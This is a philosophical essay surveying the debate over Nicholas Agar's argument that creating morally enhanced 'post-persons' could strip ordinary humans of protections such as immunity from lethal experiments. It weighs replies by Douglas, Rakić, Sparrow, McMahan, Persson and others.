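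People are wary of moral deference even when nobody stands to gain from it. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Kazakhstan can reasonably take a geographer's word for it. But if she stopped eating meat just because a clever friend told her it was wrong, and could give no reason of her own, she would seem to have missed something. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains this wariness by comparing moral deference to deferring to someone who is no better placed to judge than you are, which also seems odd. If that is right, Agar can say that wariness about deferring to enhanced beings would be misplaced, because they would not be ordinary persons' peers. But he would first have to show that they were better judges of morality, not just cleverer, and ordinary persons could test that only on questions where they already trusted their own answers.

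Wasserman also doubts that enhanced beings would claim a higher status in good faith, since they would be judging their own claim, with livers, votes and land at stake. An enslaved man in Virginia in 1830 who deferred to better-educated people about his moral status would often have been deferring to his owner. Agar could fairly answer that the owner had more schooling but not a better mind, and that better minds would see through self-serving theories. That may be true, but clever people are also good at inventing such theories.

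Sincere judges might conclude that ordinary persons are not persons at all, rather than that they rank second among persons, which is a more drastic conclusion than Agar considers. Sparrow argues that what counts as practical reasoning, or as a proper justification, depends partly on what is normal among those taking part. Post-persons might come to measure these abilities by their own standards and judge ordinary persons much as adults judge children, who can give reasons up to a point. Sparrow imagines creatures that live for 100,000 years and regard human beings as gadflies, unable to sustain a thought long enough to reason effectively. He thinks their conclusion might even be justified. If Buchanan is right that what matters is being able to answer for oneself at all, the conclusion would be a mistake, and post-persons who acted on it would unintentionally violate entitlements on an enormous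 scale.

### Would post-persons keep to what morality permits?

Sparrow thinks the most important question is how post-persons would be likely to act, whether or not they would be justified. As evidence, he looks at how persons treat beings of lower status. Humans abuse animals on a huge scale although the animals' suffering matters morally, and they exploit primates that have as good a claim to be persons as many humans do. They also put human infants ahead of animals with a better claim to be persons, which suggests to Sparrow that being human counts for more in practice than being a person. He suspects that people define the higher-status group partly by contrast with creatures that anyone may mistreat. If so, post-persons might have a social motive for treating ordinary persons badly, as well as any practical one.

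Agar also argues from animals, inferring from how rhesus monkeys fare that ordinary persons would be worse off in a mixed society. Douglas objects that this inference is inconsistent with Agar's assumption that post-persons would never mistreat anybody, because people frequently mistreat animals. The right comparison would be with a world in which people did to monkeys only what morality allows, and it is far from clear how monkeys would fare there. Sparrow can appeal to how people have actually treated animals because he has dropped the assumption that post-persons would behave well.

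Sparrow's evidence comes from a single species, and ordinary persons would differ from monkeys in ways that might protect them. They could be post-persons' employers and fellow voters, could argue with them, at least at first, and would have brought some of them up. But animals' inability to object is not the only reason people mistreat them. Many people know about the suffering, disapprove of it and pay for it anyway. Much greater intelligence has not made human beings treat weaker creatures well, even by their own standards, so there is little reason to expect that still greater intelligence alone would make post-persons do so.

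### Post-persons who always do what they think right

One response is to create only post-persons who would behave well. Rakić (2015), in *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, defines post-persons as beings who would always do what they believed to be right. Sentient animals cannot reason about morality, while ordinary persons can but don't always act on their conclusions. Rakić imagines his unenhanced self, tired, taking the last seat on a bus ahead of a heavily pregnant woman even though he knows he shouldn't. He thinks the difference between ordinary persons and post-persons is big enough to amount to a higher moral status. This difference is easier to describe than the mysterious reasoning Agar has in mind, but Buchanan's reply to DeGrazia applies here too. Such beings might only be more admirable, without having a higher status.

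Post-persons who always acted on their moral beliefs would never take more than they thought they were due, but they might be wrong about what they were due. In *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck believes he ought to turn in Jim, a runaway slave, but cannot bring himself to do it. If he had always acted on his moral beliefs, he would have turned Jim in. Greater strength of will would protect ordinary persons only if post-persons' beliefs about them were sound, which brings back the difficulties about who should judge.

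Rakić gives two reasons to expect those beliefs to be kind. People already hesitate to wipe out other species, chimpanzees and dogs more than cockroaches, and morally better beings should hesitate even more to wipe out humans. Post-persons would also owe their existence to a decision by ordinary persons, and might feel a duty to them. He thinks they would be less likely to feel this duty if anyone had forced that decision, which is one reason he wants moral enhancement to be voluntary.

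The point about wiping out species does little to answer Agar, whose main examples concern sacrifice for a benefit, because a species can sacrifice some members of another without destroying it. Rakić himself observes that most people are readier to approve of medical experiments on rats than of killing animals for fur or ivory, and Agar predicts medical experiments. Rakić also concedes that post-persons might sacrifice ordinary persons in some emergencies or for some great benefits. The debt is a better reason for hope, but post-persons would owe it to the people who created them, and gratitude doesn't usually extend to everyone who was alive at the time.

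Crutchfield, in *Engendering Moral Post-persons*, is more optimistic. A permission to sacrifice ordinary persons harms nobody unless somebody uses it, so Agar has to show that post-persons would. Crutchfield expects morally enhanced post-persons to be at least as good as the best human beings, who put other people's interests ahead of their own. One such person was Leopold Socha, a Polish sewer inspector who risked his life in 1943 and 1944 to bring food, medicine and Sabbath candles to a group of Jews hiding in the sewers of Lvov. Post-persons like Socha would give up a benefit rather than take it at an ordinary person's expense.

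But unselfish people still have to choose between others. A scientist who tests a treatment for Parkinson's disease on monkeys may be acting only for her patients. A post-person as selfless as Socha could likewise experiment on ordinary persons for the sake of other post-persons, and if post-persons really had a higher moral status, morality might permit this. Crutchfield considers the objection that post-persons would favour their equals, and replies that concern for others widens as moral status rises, from dogs through chimpanzees to people. That may be true, but people have the widest concern of the three and still slaughter animals for food.

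Another of Crutchfield's examples shows how hard it is to tell who is good. Jean Vanier founded the L'Arche communities, where volunteers live with people who have mental disabilities, and many people regarded him as a saint. In 2020, the year after he died, an inquiry published by L'Arche found that he had drawn six women into manipulative and abusive sexual relationships. If people can misjudge a man they have watched for decades, they should be slow to certify the goodness of a new kind of being before it exists.

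### Would a decision to end humanity be right?

Rakić goes much further, arguing that even if morally enhanced post-persons decided to annihilate humanity, their decision would necessarily be morally superior to ordinary persons' wish to go on existing. He presents this as a deduction from the premises that morally enhanced persons make better moral judgments than ordinary persons and that post-persons, as he defines them, are morally enhanced. He adds that people have a duty to improve their moral judgments, and therefore a duty to create post-persons. In his view, fear for one's own life might make refusal understandable but not morally justified, and he suspects that worrying about the distant survival of the species is a kind of narcissism.

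The syllogism is valid, but its first premise conflates readiness to act on moral beliefs with better moral judgment. Rakić mainly emphasizes readiness to act, but a strong-willed Huck would be readier to act without judging any better. Rakić also says that moral enhancement includes a better understanding of morality. That makes the premise true, but only by definition, so it gives no information about how any real attempt at enhancement would turn out.

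Even if the premise is true, it shows only that post-persons would generally have better judgment than ordinary persons. A doctor with a better record than her colleagues can still be wrong about a particular patient. Post-persons could likewise be wrong about annihilation, the one decision that ordinary persons could never ask them to reconsider afterwards.

A decision by post-persons to annihilate humanity would also be evidence about whether their enhancement had worked. Rakić expects morally enhanced post-persons to spare humanity. If some of them announced that they would not, an ordinary person could conclude either that annihilation was right or that the enhancement had failed, and failure would be much more likely. In the same way, if a calculator that had always been reliable gave 12 as the product of 7 and 8, most people would conclude that it was broken. Crutchfield's argument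 has a similar problem, because he counts every possible outcome in its favour. He says that if post-persons turned out to be nothing like the people now regarded as moral exemplars, this would show that people were wrong about morality and needed post-persons all the more. His argument therefore can't reassure anyone about which outcome to expect.

Rakić is right that wanting to survive doesn't prove that one ought to. But people who have a duty to improve their own moral judgment do not fulfil it by creating somebody else who judges better, least of all somebody who then kills them. His claim that whatever post-persons decide is necessarily morally superior would also mean that nothing they decided to do could wrong anybody, and that a transition would count as orderly even if it left no ordinary persons alive.

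### Going quietly

Agar says little to defend the assumption that the transition would be peaceful. He points out that scarcity need not lead to fighting, so a peaceful transition is possible. That is enough for his purpose, because he only asks what would follow if the transition were peaceful, but it gives no reason to expect that it would be.

An orderly transition would require a great deal of ordinary persons as well as post-persons. Agar thinks it would be acceptable to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to stop the reactor from destroying a town. Even people who agree would hardly blame a worker who ran for the door. In a mixed society, ordinary persons would face sacrifices for reasons they could not understand, on the authority of the beings who benefited. Some might submit, but others would hide or take up arms. While ordinary persons still commanded the police and the army,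 they could probably stop the sacrifices, though they might wrong post-persons by doing so if post-persons really had a higher moral status. Later, post-persons might be powerful enough to make resistance pointless, but they could keep order this way even if the sacrifices were unjust.

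## Would ordinary persons lose protections they now have?

Whether such sacrifices would be unjust depends on how strong ordinary persons' current protection against them is and what it rests on. The rule most relevant to Agar's fears dates from 1947, when three judges at Nuremberg tried Nazi doctors for experimenting on prisoners. According to MIT Technology Review, the judges sentenced seven defendants to death and then wrote rules for the use of human beings in all medical research. Their code begins: "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." It makes no exception for experiments that would save thousands of lives. Under the code, researchers should also build on the results of earlier animal experiments, which do not require the animals' consent.

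Agar's worry is that once there were post-persons, ordinary persons would belong with the animals, or a good part of the way towards them.

### How inviolable is a person now?

McMahan observes in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* that few people believe in absolute protection, and he also argues against it. His example is torture, which many liberals believe is always wrong. If it is, there must be a line between torture and treatment that is merely very nasty. The mildest act of torture is hardly worse for the victim than the harshest act that falls just short of it. Yet an absolutist has to say that an interrogator may do the lesser act to prevent a catastrophe, but may not do the slightly worse one even to prevent a far greater catastrophe. McMahan thinks it is arbitrary for such a small difference to determine what is permitted. He finds the same problem in an absolute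 ban on killing the innocent, because some acts only just count as killing and some victims only just count as innocent.

The argument closely resembles Ebert's objection to thresholds of moral status, so it is awkward for anyone who also believes in such thresholds, as McMahan is inclined to. But most people will accept his conclusion without the argument.

McMahan supposes, for the sake of argument, that everyone agrees it is permissible to kill one innocent person if nothing else will stop the wrongful killing of about a thousand others. He finds it plausible that if those saved were post-persons, saving 950 or 900 would justify killing one ordinary person. But saving a thousand ordinary persons might not justify killing one post-person; it might take 1,100, or even 2,000.

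These figures contain two separate changes. Suppose that people's claims to rescue simply add up. McMahan doesn't say this, but it is the easiest way to read him. One ordinary person's right not to be killed then weighs as much as 1,000 ordinary claims to rescue. If 900 post-persons are enough to override that right, each of their claims must weigh 1,000/900, or about 1.11 times as much as an ordinary one. The ordinary person's right hasn't weakened, but the claims weighed against it are stronger. The figures of 1,100 and 2,000 concern a post-person's right not to be killed, which would be between 1.1 and 2 times as strong as an ordinary person's.

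Even the figure of 900 may have little to do with status. McMahan also supposes that post-persons would live longer and have a greater capacity for well-being, so killing 900 of them might destroy as much future happiness as killing a thousand ordinary persons. A cleaner test would compare 900 dying post-persons with a thousand dying ordinary persons who have just as little to look forward to. In that case, it is much less obvious that 900 would be enough.

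### From emergencies to opportunities

Agar calls cases like McMahan's "supreme emergencies", and grants that if they stayed rare, ordinary persons might not lose very much. He worries more about "supreme opportunities". Human beings sacrifice animals for benefits all the time. Researchers use monkeys to study human diseases because monkeys are close relatives of ours and fall ill in similar ways. Post-persons would have developed from ordinary persons, so if they had diseases of their own, ordinary persons might be the best experimental subjects available.

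Agar also expects post-persons to find uses for ordinary persons that nobody can now foresee, much as people have found uses for things that apes ignore. He cites the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that enhanced minds will spread through the universe and turn all its matter and energy into material for thinking, which could include human brains. This is a poor example of a use worth killing for, because the brains of everyone now alive weigh about eleven million tonnes, a tiny fraction of the rock in even a small asteroid belt. Medical research is a better example, because an ordinary person's body would offer researchers something that rock couldn't.

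The frequency of these opportunities matters far more than the difference between 1,000 lives and 900. Suppose that in a country of ten million ordinary persons, an emergency forces officials to sacrifice one of them every ten years. Each person's risk is 1 in 100 million a year. If the threshold falls from 1,000 lives to 900, and emergencies become rarer in proportion to their size, about 11% more of them will qualify, and the risk will rise only to 1 in 90 million. If researchers instead use 1,000 ordinary persons a year in fatal experiments, each person's risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, ten thousand times the original risk, and about 1 in 125 over eighty years.

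Americans run a similar risk, roughly 1 in 10,000, of dying on the roads each year, and most of them still drive. But nobody chooses who dies in a car crash, whereas researchers would look for subjects with particular genes or illnesses. Some families would therefore face a risk far above 1 in 10,000, and others almost none.

Douglas suggested to Agar that if the difference in status were real but small, it might matter only in emergencies. The difference in McMahan's figures is about that small. Agar's comparison with Spanish classes implies that he expects a much larger one. Ordinary persons' safety would depend heavily on the size of the difference, which nobody can measure.

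Agar notes that, even among persons, an emergency may justify killing one person to save many, but the prospect of a great medical benefit does not. The distinction is less clear than he suggests, because a cure for a fatal disease is a benefit that also prevents many deaths. The Nuremberg code would forbid a single lethal experiment even if it yielded a vaccine that saved 10,000 children, ten times as many people as would be saved in McMahan's example.

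Part of the explanation may be that experimenters can almost never be certain that killing someone will save others. In McMahan's example, killing one person will definitely save the thousand and nothing else will. Real researchers have to guess, and some of the doctors on trial at Nuremberg had told themselves that their experiments would save soldiers. A ban on lethal experiments makes sense for people who guess badly and have a motive to guess wrong. Post-persons might guess much better, which would weaken the case for the ban even if nobody's status had changed. But many people would think it wrong to kill an unwilling subject even if the vaccine were certain to work, so they must believe that something about persons rules it out.

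### Capacity or rank?

Agar considers two explanations of what that something is. One is that a person has certain capacities, such as practical reasoning. He calls this a non-relational property, because she would have it no matter who else existed. The other is that nobody involved has a higher moral status than she does. This is a relational property, so she could lose it without changing herself. Similarly, if Turkey joined the European Union, Mont Blanc would still be about 4,800 metres high, but it would no longer be the highest mountain in the Union, because Turkey's Mount Ararat is higher.

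The bus driver will still be protected after post-persons arrive if his protection comes from a capacity he has. A post-person who experimented on him against his will would then wrong him just as an ordinary doctor would today. But if his protection comes from his rank, he will lose it as soon as somebody outranks him.

Agar needs the explanation from rank. He can't extend his argument from emergencies to opportunities merely by supposing that post-persons count for more. If medical benefits to ordinary persons weigh nothing against one person's right not to die in an experiment, then benefits to beings who count 1.11 or a hundred times as much also weigh nothing. If they weigh a little, a big enough multiple could override the right, but it might have to be enormous. It is simpler for Agar to hold that the right stops applying.

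Those who base moral status on capacity can appeal to Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he distinguished things that have a price, which can be replaced by something of equal value, from persons, who have a dignity that has no equivalent. Agar concedes that this counts against him, but thinks Kantians could accept a small amendment. They could keep all of Kant's conclusions about the situations that most interested him, in which nobody ranks above an ordinary person, and revise his view only for societies with post-persons.

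Agar's amendment is significant because a Kantian who accepted it would give up something Kant meant to say. Kant had thought about beings above humanity, since he believed in God and held that the moral law applies to every rational being, human or not. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he wrote that nobody, not even God, may use a human being merely as a means.

Kant could still be wrong, but there is a good reason to agree with him here. A researcher can explain an experiment to the bus driver and ask him to take part, and he can refuse, whereas a monkey can only struggle. The driver could still refuse after post-persons arrived, and he would mean the same thing by it. Post-persons might think his reasons were silly, but a doctor today is not allowed to experiment on a patient who refuses for silly reasons. The philosopher Warren Quinn made the related point that if other people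 may use a man's body whenever they need it more than he does, it doesn't really belong to him.

A serious problem for the explanation from capacity is that infants and some severely disabled adults cannot refuse an experiment either. McMahan observes that most people would accept killing a chimpanzee for its organs to save a human adult, but nobody proposes killing a human being with lower mental capacities than the chimpanzee. Either something besides capacity protects such people or, as McMahan suspects, ordinary beliefs about them are inconsistent. Appealing to rank doesn't solve the problem, because we would still need to explain why they hold the highest rank.

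### The evidence from animals

Agar uses two cases to support protection by rank. People think it is acceptable to feed carrots to rabbits and to perform painful and lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to treat serious human diseases. In each case, something with a lower status is sacrificed to benefit a being with a higher one. Agar infers that post-persons would probably be permitted to treat ordinary persons the same way.

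The carrot example adds no evidence, because a carrot has nothing to lose. Douglas's objection still applies to the example of animals, since only what people may rightly do to them is evidence for Agar. McMahan doubts that much of what people do to animals is right. He calls the extra pleasure of a meal with meat trivial, and thinks that people who campaign for the rights of the severely cognitively disabled ought to become vegetarians for consistency. Fabiano (2024), in *Persons vs. supra-persons and the undermining of individual interests*, agrees with Agar that beings with a higher status would be harder to sacrifice. But like Sparrow, he takes the treatment of animals as evidence that having a higher status does not guarantee that a being will avoid doing wrongful harm. An experiment on a monkey supports Agar's argument if it is justified and Fabiano's if it is not.

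Even if some of these experiments are justified, that doesn't show that rank is the reason. Monkeys rank below human beings, but they also lack practical reasoning, so they would have less protection than persons whether protection depends on rank or on that capacity. A useful test case would need to involve beings that differ from persons in only one of these respects.

Some animals are sacrificed for others of similar status. Wildlife centres feed dead chicks to injured owls, and vaccine companies infect beagles with parvovirus to protect other dogs. The owls don't outrank the chicks, at least not by much, and the other dogs don't outrank the beagles at all. If having the highest status among those involved were enough to protect a being from sacrifice, nobody could justify infecting the beagles. Dog owners also benefit, but most people who accept the research would still accept it if the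 vaccine were for wild wolves. So something about beagles themselves, rather than their status relative to those who benefit, seems to make them available for research.

Agar could reply that protection from sacrifice requires having the highest status anywhere, not just among those involved. But then beagles would be protected in any world that had no cleverer animals, which is hard to believe. A better reply is that protection requires both practical reasoning and the highest status. Animals provide no evidence for or against this claim, because they fail the first condition. To support it, he needs a case in which a being can reason but another has higher status, and only the arrival of post-persons could provide one.

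Michael Hauskeller, another philosopher who commented on Agar's article, denies that a higher moral status would by itself entitle post-persons to sacrifice ordinary persons. He thinks talk of moral status is mostly convenient shorthand for differences in capacity that strike people as morally relevant. A rock has no status because it can't feel or think, so nothing anyone does can hurt it. If he is right, whether post-persons may experiment on the bus driver depends on what the experiment would do to him, and it would hurt and kill him exactly as it would now. Hauskeller does accept, in a passage that Terrill (2022) quotes in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, that in emergencies people sometimes cannot protect everyone and have to sacrifice some to save others.

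Hauskeller's view doesn't completely protect ordinary persons, because even if "moral status" is only shorthand, it can be shorthand for a comparison of what different beings are owed. As on the interest-based view, post-persons might have the stronger claim in an emergency if they have more to lose by dying, but not if they only need relief from a minor ailment.

Terrill takes nearly the opposite view. He assumes that full moral status is the single highest level and that post-persons would hold it. Ordinary persons would then drop to partial status, along with other sentient beings, because their capacities would be rudimentary by comparison. Their present belief that they have full status would have been a convenient fiction. This view makes protection depend directly on rank, and it confuses two senses of "rudimentary": less developed than someone else's, and barely developed at all.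 Ordinary persons' capacities could be rudimentary in the first sense without being so in the second, just as a schoolgirl can do long division even though a mathematician is far more skilled.

Terrill proposes that people protect themselves in advance by strengthening the protections that go with partial status, starting with those of animals. He quotes the philosopher Mary Anne Warren's principle that no one should kill sentient beings or make them suffer unless there is no other feasible way to further the goals of beings with a stronger status. This principle would give ordinary persons only limited protection, because a post-person who needed human subjects and had tried everything else would meet its condition.

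### Immunity to permissible harm

Douglas calls the loss that Agar fears a "meta-harm". An experiment harms its subject, and a change that makes it permissible to experiment on her might harm her too, because it leaves her less protected. Crutchfield's view, that such a permission harms nobody until somebody uses it, seems too simple. In medieval England, anyone could kill an outlaw without punishment. An outlaw whom nobody ever attacked still spent years in fear. He had also lost a legal status that his neighbours had, and he might have minded that even if he had known that nobody would attack him.

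Buchanan questioned whether post-persons would harm ordinary persons in this way. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, argues that this response fails and offers another. Ordinary persons might become less immune to permissible harm, but the overall distribution of immunity need not get worse, because other beings would have more of it.

Whether the distribution gets worse depends on how one judges it. If one person in fifty became a post-person in a country of ten million, 200,000 people would gain immunity and 9.8 million might lose some. Someone who cared about the total would compare how much each side gained or lost, while an egalitarian would dislike the new gap whatever the total. Douglas's point fairly answers the claim that post-persons would make the world worse from an impartial point of view, but it wouldn't answer the bus driver if he complained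 that he used to be safe from researchers and now isn't.

Terrill reports that Douglas also describes moral status as a positional good, meaning that its value to someone depends on how much of it others have. Terrill goes further and compares immunity to a zero-sum game, in which one being's gain is another's loss. That would be true if protection came from rank, but if it comes from capacity, it is more like immunity to measles, which a child doesn't lose when her neighbour gets a better vaccine. Post-persons might then be safer than anyone is today without the driver's right not to be killed becoming any weaker. He would be slightly worse off in emergencies, for the reason McMahan's figures illustrate, but using him in a laboratory would be no easier to justify.

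### If a protection lapses, has anyone violated it?

Suppose that protection does come from rank, and that the driver's protection lapses when post-persons arrive. It may seem that nobody has violated it, because it no longer exists. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made the best-known argument for this way of thinking in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992), an essay about land that settlers took from indigenous peoples.

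Waldron imagines several groups living on a savanna, each with its own waterhole. While there is plenty of water, each group may keep the others away from its hole. Then every hole dries up except one. The group that owns it acquired it fairly, but may no longer keep the others out and must agree on how to ration the water. In a second version, one of the other groups had pushed its way in out of greed before the other holes dried up. That was unjust at the time, because the intruders had their own water. But once their hole is dry, they are entitled to a share, and changed circumstances have superseded the injustice.

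Agar could similarly say that the driver's protection always depended on nobody outranking him, just as the right to keep others away from a waterhole depended on their having water elsewhere. But the owners of the last waterhole keep much more than the driver would, because their thirst still counts as much as anyone else's even though they have to share. Waldron's example shows how a claim to a resource can shrink, so it applies fairly well to livers and houses, but it applies to the driver's protection against lethal experiments only if his body is also a resource to ration.

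Nobody on the savanna caused the disaster, whereas the creators of post-persons would themselves cause the change in circumstances. Waldron considers the objection that his view gives people an incentive to seize land and wait for their possession to become rightful. He replies that the owners would have had to share after the disaster even if nobody had invaded, so the invasion makes no difference to what the owners now owe. The creators of post-persons couldn't give this reply, because ordinary persons would have kept their protection if the creators had done nothing.

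Suppose one group poisons every waterhole except its neighbours' and then asks them for a drink. Because the group's children are thirsty, the neighbours may lose their right to keep them out. But the group can't use the loss of that right to justify the poisoning. New York's highest court reasoned similarly in *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889). Elmer Palmer had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. Although the will was valid, the court would not let him profit from his crime.

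A supporter of enhancement could fairly object that creating post-persons, unlike poisoning, may not be wrong to begin with. People change one another's circumstances all the time. A couple who have a baby increase competition for places at the local school, but they violate nobody's entitlements, even if a neighbour's child has to go to a worse one. However, the baby will compete with the neighbour's child on equal terms, and its birth doesn't make it permissible to experiment on the neighbours.

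Some entitlements also include a claim that others not bring them to an end. A man who promises to sell a painting on Friday and burns it on Thursday has broken his promise, even though he has nothing left to sell on Friday. Protection against lethal experiments is more like the promise than like a school place. It would protect people very little if researchers could get round it by first creating a being of higher status and then experimenting for that being's benefit.

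If this is right, people who knowingly created post-persons would violate ordinary persons' entitlements by doing so, even if every later sacrifice were permissible. The transition would then not be orderly in Agar's sense. If protection instead comes from capacity, ordinary persons would never lose it, and the experiments would violate their entitlements. Agar can combine an orderly transition with permissible experiments afterward only if protection depends on rank and ordinary persons have no claim against those who deliberately take their rank away.

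Waldron's reasoning gives more support to those who had no part in the change. A post-person whose parents chose her enhancements didn't bring about the driver's loss of protection, and neither did a country whose neighbour created the first post-persons against its wishes. The engineer is in a weaker position if she chose enhancement as an adult, knowing how it would affect the driver's protection. Even if she meant him no harm, she can hardly treat his loss as something that happened independently of her.

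## Could compensation, greater benefits or consent justify the loss?

The engineer might still justify the driver's loss by compensating him, showing that others had gained far more than he lost, or pointing out that he had voted for it. Agar doubts that ordinary persons would get enough in return. He says much less about benefits to others, and nothing about votes, because he thinks there is an easy way to avoid the loss.

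### Needs that nobody has to create

Post-persons could be well off and still be morally needy in Agar's sense. A healthy, wealthy engineer would be needy in this sense if other people had to put her needs before the driver's. Once she exists, they can't ignore those needs. But nobody has a duty to create post-persons, so people can prevent such needs from arising by not creating them. Similarly, a farmer who can't feed another horse wrongs no foal by deciding not to breed one.

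But an act can be permissible even if nobody has a duty to do it. People are allowed to open a bakery, though nobody has to and a new one might ruin the old one across the street. Most people also think a couple may have a child they know will probably inherit an illness that is expensive to treat, even though the child's needs will come before those of healthier patients.

Unlike a post-person's claim, this child's claim depends on how ill the child is. A neighbour's child who was equally ill would have an equal claim, and nobody may experiment on the neighbours to find a cure. So neediness contributes little to Agar's argument. His objection depends on the protection that ordinary persons would lose.

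Some philosophers also doubt his premise that there is no duty. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024) discusses the common view that, other things being equal, people may create someone with a good life but don't have to. It argues that every version of this view faces problems in cases where a choice affects who will exist. Without the view, the good lives post-persons would have might be a reason to create them. But people could act on the same reason by having more ordinary children, which would not reduce the driver's protection. Supporters of creating post-persons would have to show that their lives would be enough better than ordinary lives to justify the driver's loss of protection.

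### Why Agar expects little compensation

On Douglas's reading of Agar, a benefit compensates someone for a harm only if she gets the benefit herself and ends up no worse off overall. Agar thinks ordinary persons would rarely be compensated, because a low status gives its holder more protection from harm than claim to benefits. Scientists use rhesus monkeys to study Parkinson's disease, but people would strongly object if a doctor put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for treatment. It would also be a serious mistake to use new building techniques to make stimulating enclosures for sheep while people still needed better housing. Agar expects that ordinary persons would likewise have to wait until post-persons had everything they needed. Their best hope would be for technology to produce enough for everyone at once.

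This argument works best for goods that somebody has to hand out, but other benefits spread without anyone distributing them. In the mid-twentieth century, vets around the Serengeti vaccinated cattle against rinderpest for the sake of the cattle and their owners. Wildebeest then stopped catching the disease from the cattle, and the wildebeest population rose from about 250,000 in 1961 to more than a million by the late 1970s. Douglas reports that Buchanan expects enhancement to benefit the unenhanced similarly, by lowering prices, speeding up science and helping to control pandemics and climate change.

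Such benefits could easily outweigh the average person's risk. The country of ten million ordinary persons loses 1,000 of them a year to fatal experiments. In a rich country of that size, about 90,000 people die each year even without such experiments. If the experiments led to medicines that prevented 2% of those deaths, they would save 1,800 people a year, and an ordinary person would be safer than before.

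However, a hospital could offer the same trade today by killing 1,000 patients a year for research that saved 1,800, and hardly anyone would accept it. Either people value their protection from being killed for more than the years of life it gives them, or they think nobody may take it from them even in exchange for a greater benefit. Medicines also cannot compensate the 1,000 people who die, although they have the strongest claim to compensation.

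### What do people owe the animals they use?

Douglas's objection that Agar draws his evidence from a world in which people mistreat animals also applies to compensation. Douglas says that if people treated animals only as morality allowed, the animals' fate would depend on how far morality required people to compensate for the harms they caused, which Agar doesn't discuss. If the requirement were strict, animals might be no worse off than in a world without people, and Agar would have no reason to expect ordinary persons to be worse off in a world with post-persons.

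This doesn't fully answer Agar, who describes how people behave but also thinks they would be right to make the monkey and the sheep wait. Douglas needs to dispute that judgment as well, and he could do so by separating aid from debts. A being can have a strong claim against those who have used it even if its claim to aid is weak. For example, in 2013 Nottinghamshire Police began contributing to vets' bills for its retired dogs. It could have spent the money on human victims of crime, who have a higher status than dogs, but the dogs had worked for the police and some had been injured doing it.

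A strict duty of this kind would help only survivors. The US National Institutes of Health decided in 2015 to retire its research chimpanzees to a sanctuary, but this could not help those that had already died in laboratories. To compensate ordinary persons for lethal experiments, post-persons would have to improve the lives of everyone at risk before choosing any subjects. Even then, someone who died at thirty might have had too little time to enjoy the improvement.

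### Adding persons to a world of animals

Douglas also argues that creating post-persons could be right even if nobody compensated ordinary persons. He imagines a world with all of today's sentient animals but no persons, and a godlike observer deciding whether to create some. Persons would make the other animals' lives worse, partly by making it permissible to sacrifice those animals more often, but many persons would have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas thinks it is not at all clear that the observer would be wrong to create them. If the value of persons' lives can outweigh uncompensated harm to animals, the value of post-persons' lives might outweigh uncompensated harm to ordinary persons.

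The case is persuasive, but everyone who considers it is a person, and so belongs to the group the observer would create. Rhesus monkeys might judge it differently if they could consider it. Also, the harm falls on animals, and many people think only persons have rights strong enough to block such a trade. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick summed up this position, without endorsing it, as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Someone who holds it can approve of the observer's choice and still object to creating post-persons.

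John Rawls gave a well-known reason for treating trade-offs between people differently from trade-offs within one person's life. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* explains it using a visit to the dentist, which is sensible because the patient who endures the pain also avoids a worse toothache. Utilitarians apply the same reasoning to a whole society, and allow harm to one person if it prevents greater harm to others. Rawls objected that this "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". If a driver dies in an experiment that gives an engineer an extra century of life, the person harmed doesn't receive the benefit.

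Suppose the observer finds an island of ordinary persons instead of animals, and can add a second group with wonderful lives. The newcomers would carry a virus that is harmless to them but would kill one islander in a hundred. I think most people would say the observer should leave the island alone, even if the newcomers' happiness would far exceed the islanders' loss.

Rights can't rule out every trade-off, though. Governments approve vaccines that will kill a few recipients, and build roads on which some people will die. But almost everyone who faces those risks can also expect to benefit, whereas the newcomers expose the islanders to a virus and bring them no benefit. If the newcomers also brought a cure for a disease that killed one islander in ten, the choice would be much harder. Benefits to others may help to justify a loss, but they are a much stronger justification when the people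 who bear the loss share in them.

Douglas considers the reply that the harms of enhancement are matters of justice while its benefits are not, and answers that enhancement could serve justice too. Suppose a racist government kept a minority out of school, and a better government later offers them adult classes with a drug that helps them learn. The drug helps to correct an injustice. This is a good answer to someone who opposes all enhancement, but it gives little support to creating post-persons, because the members of the minority need to catch up with their neighbours, which they can do without gaining a higher moral status than anyone else.

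### Is it biased to side with ordinary persons?

In *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?*, Persson makes a similar point without appealing to the observer. He argues that even if post-persons leave ordinary persons worse off than before, this shows only that creating post-persons is bad for ordinary persons. To show that it is bad overall, Agar would have to show that the benefits to post-persons don't outweigh the burdens. Persson thinks Agar simply assumes that they don't.

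Suppose that 200,000 post-persons each gain fifty good years of life and 9.8 million ordinary persons each lose six months. The gains total 10 million years and the losses 4.9 million. Agar's own theory makes this worse for him, because if post-persons have a higher status, each of their years may count for more than a year of the driver's life.

Agar replied to his critics in *Still afraid of needy post-persons* (2013). *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* reports that he answered the charge of bias by appealing to Rawls's conception of justice. Giving priority to the worst off can explain why the driver's six months might matter more than their share of the total. Rawls also held that a society may not trade away anyone's basic liberties for greater wealth, which supports Agar's position even more. But Rawls allowed other inequalities that benefit the worst off, so a Rawlsian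 could accept richer and cleverer neighbours if the driver gained from them.

Agar must also say whose position counts. Human beings have made many monkeys worse off, and the monkeys were already badly off, but Agar doesn't conclude that human beings should never have existed. He could reply that justice in Rawls's sense holds only among persons, but post-persons might then say that it holds only among post-persons. Agar can resist this by pointing out that ordinary persons, unlike monkeys, can discuss and keep to fair terms. However, this reply appeals to their capacities, which is hard to reconcile with his view that rank is what protects them.

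A better defence is that the driver already exists when the decision is made and can lose something, whereas a post-person whom nobody has created can't be deprived of her fifty years. Persson has since denied this, arguing in *Inclusive Ethics* that never existing is worse for merely possible persons than having a good life would have been. Bykvist and Campbell dispute this view in *Persson’s Merely Possible Persons*. If Persson were right, a decision not to create post-persons would also have victims, possibly an enormous number of them.

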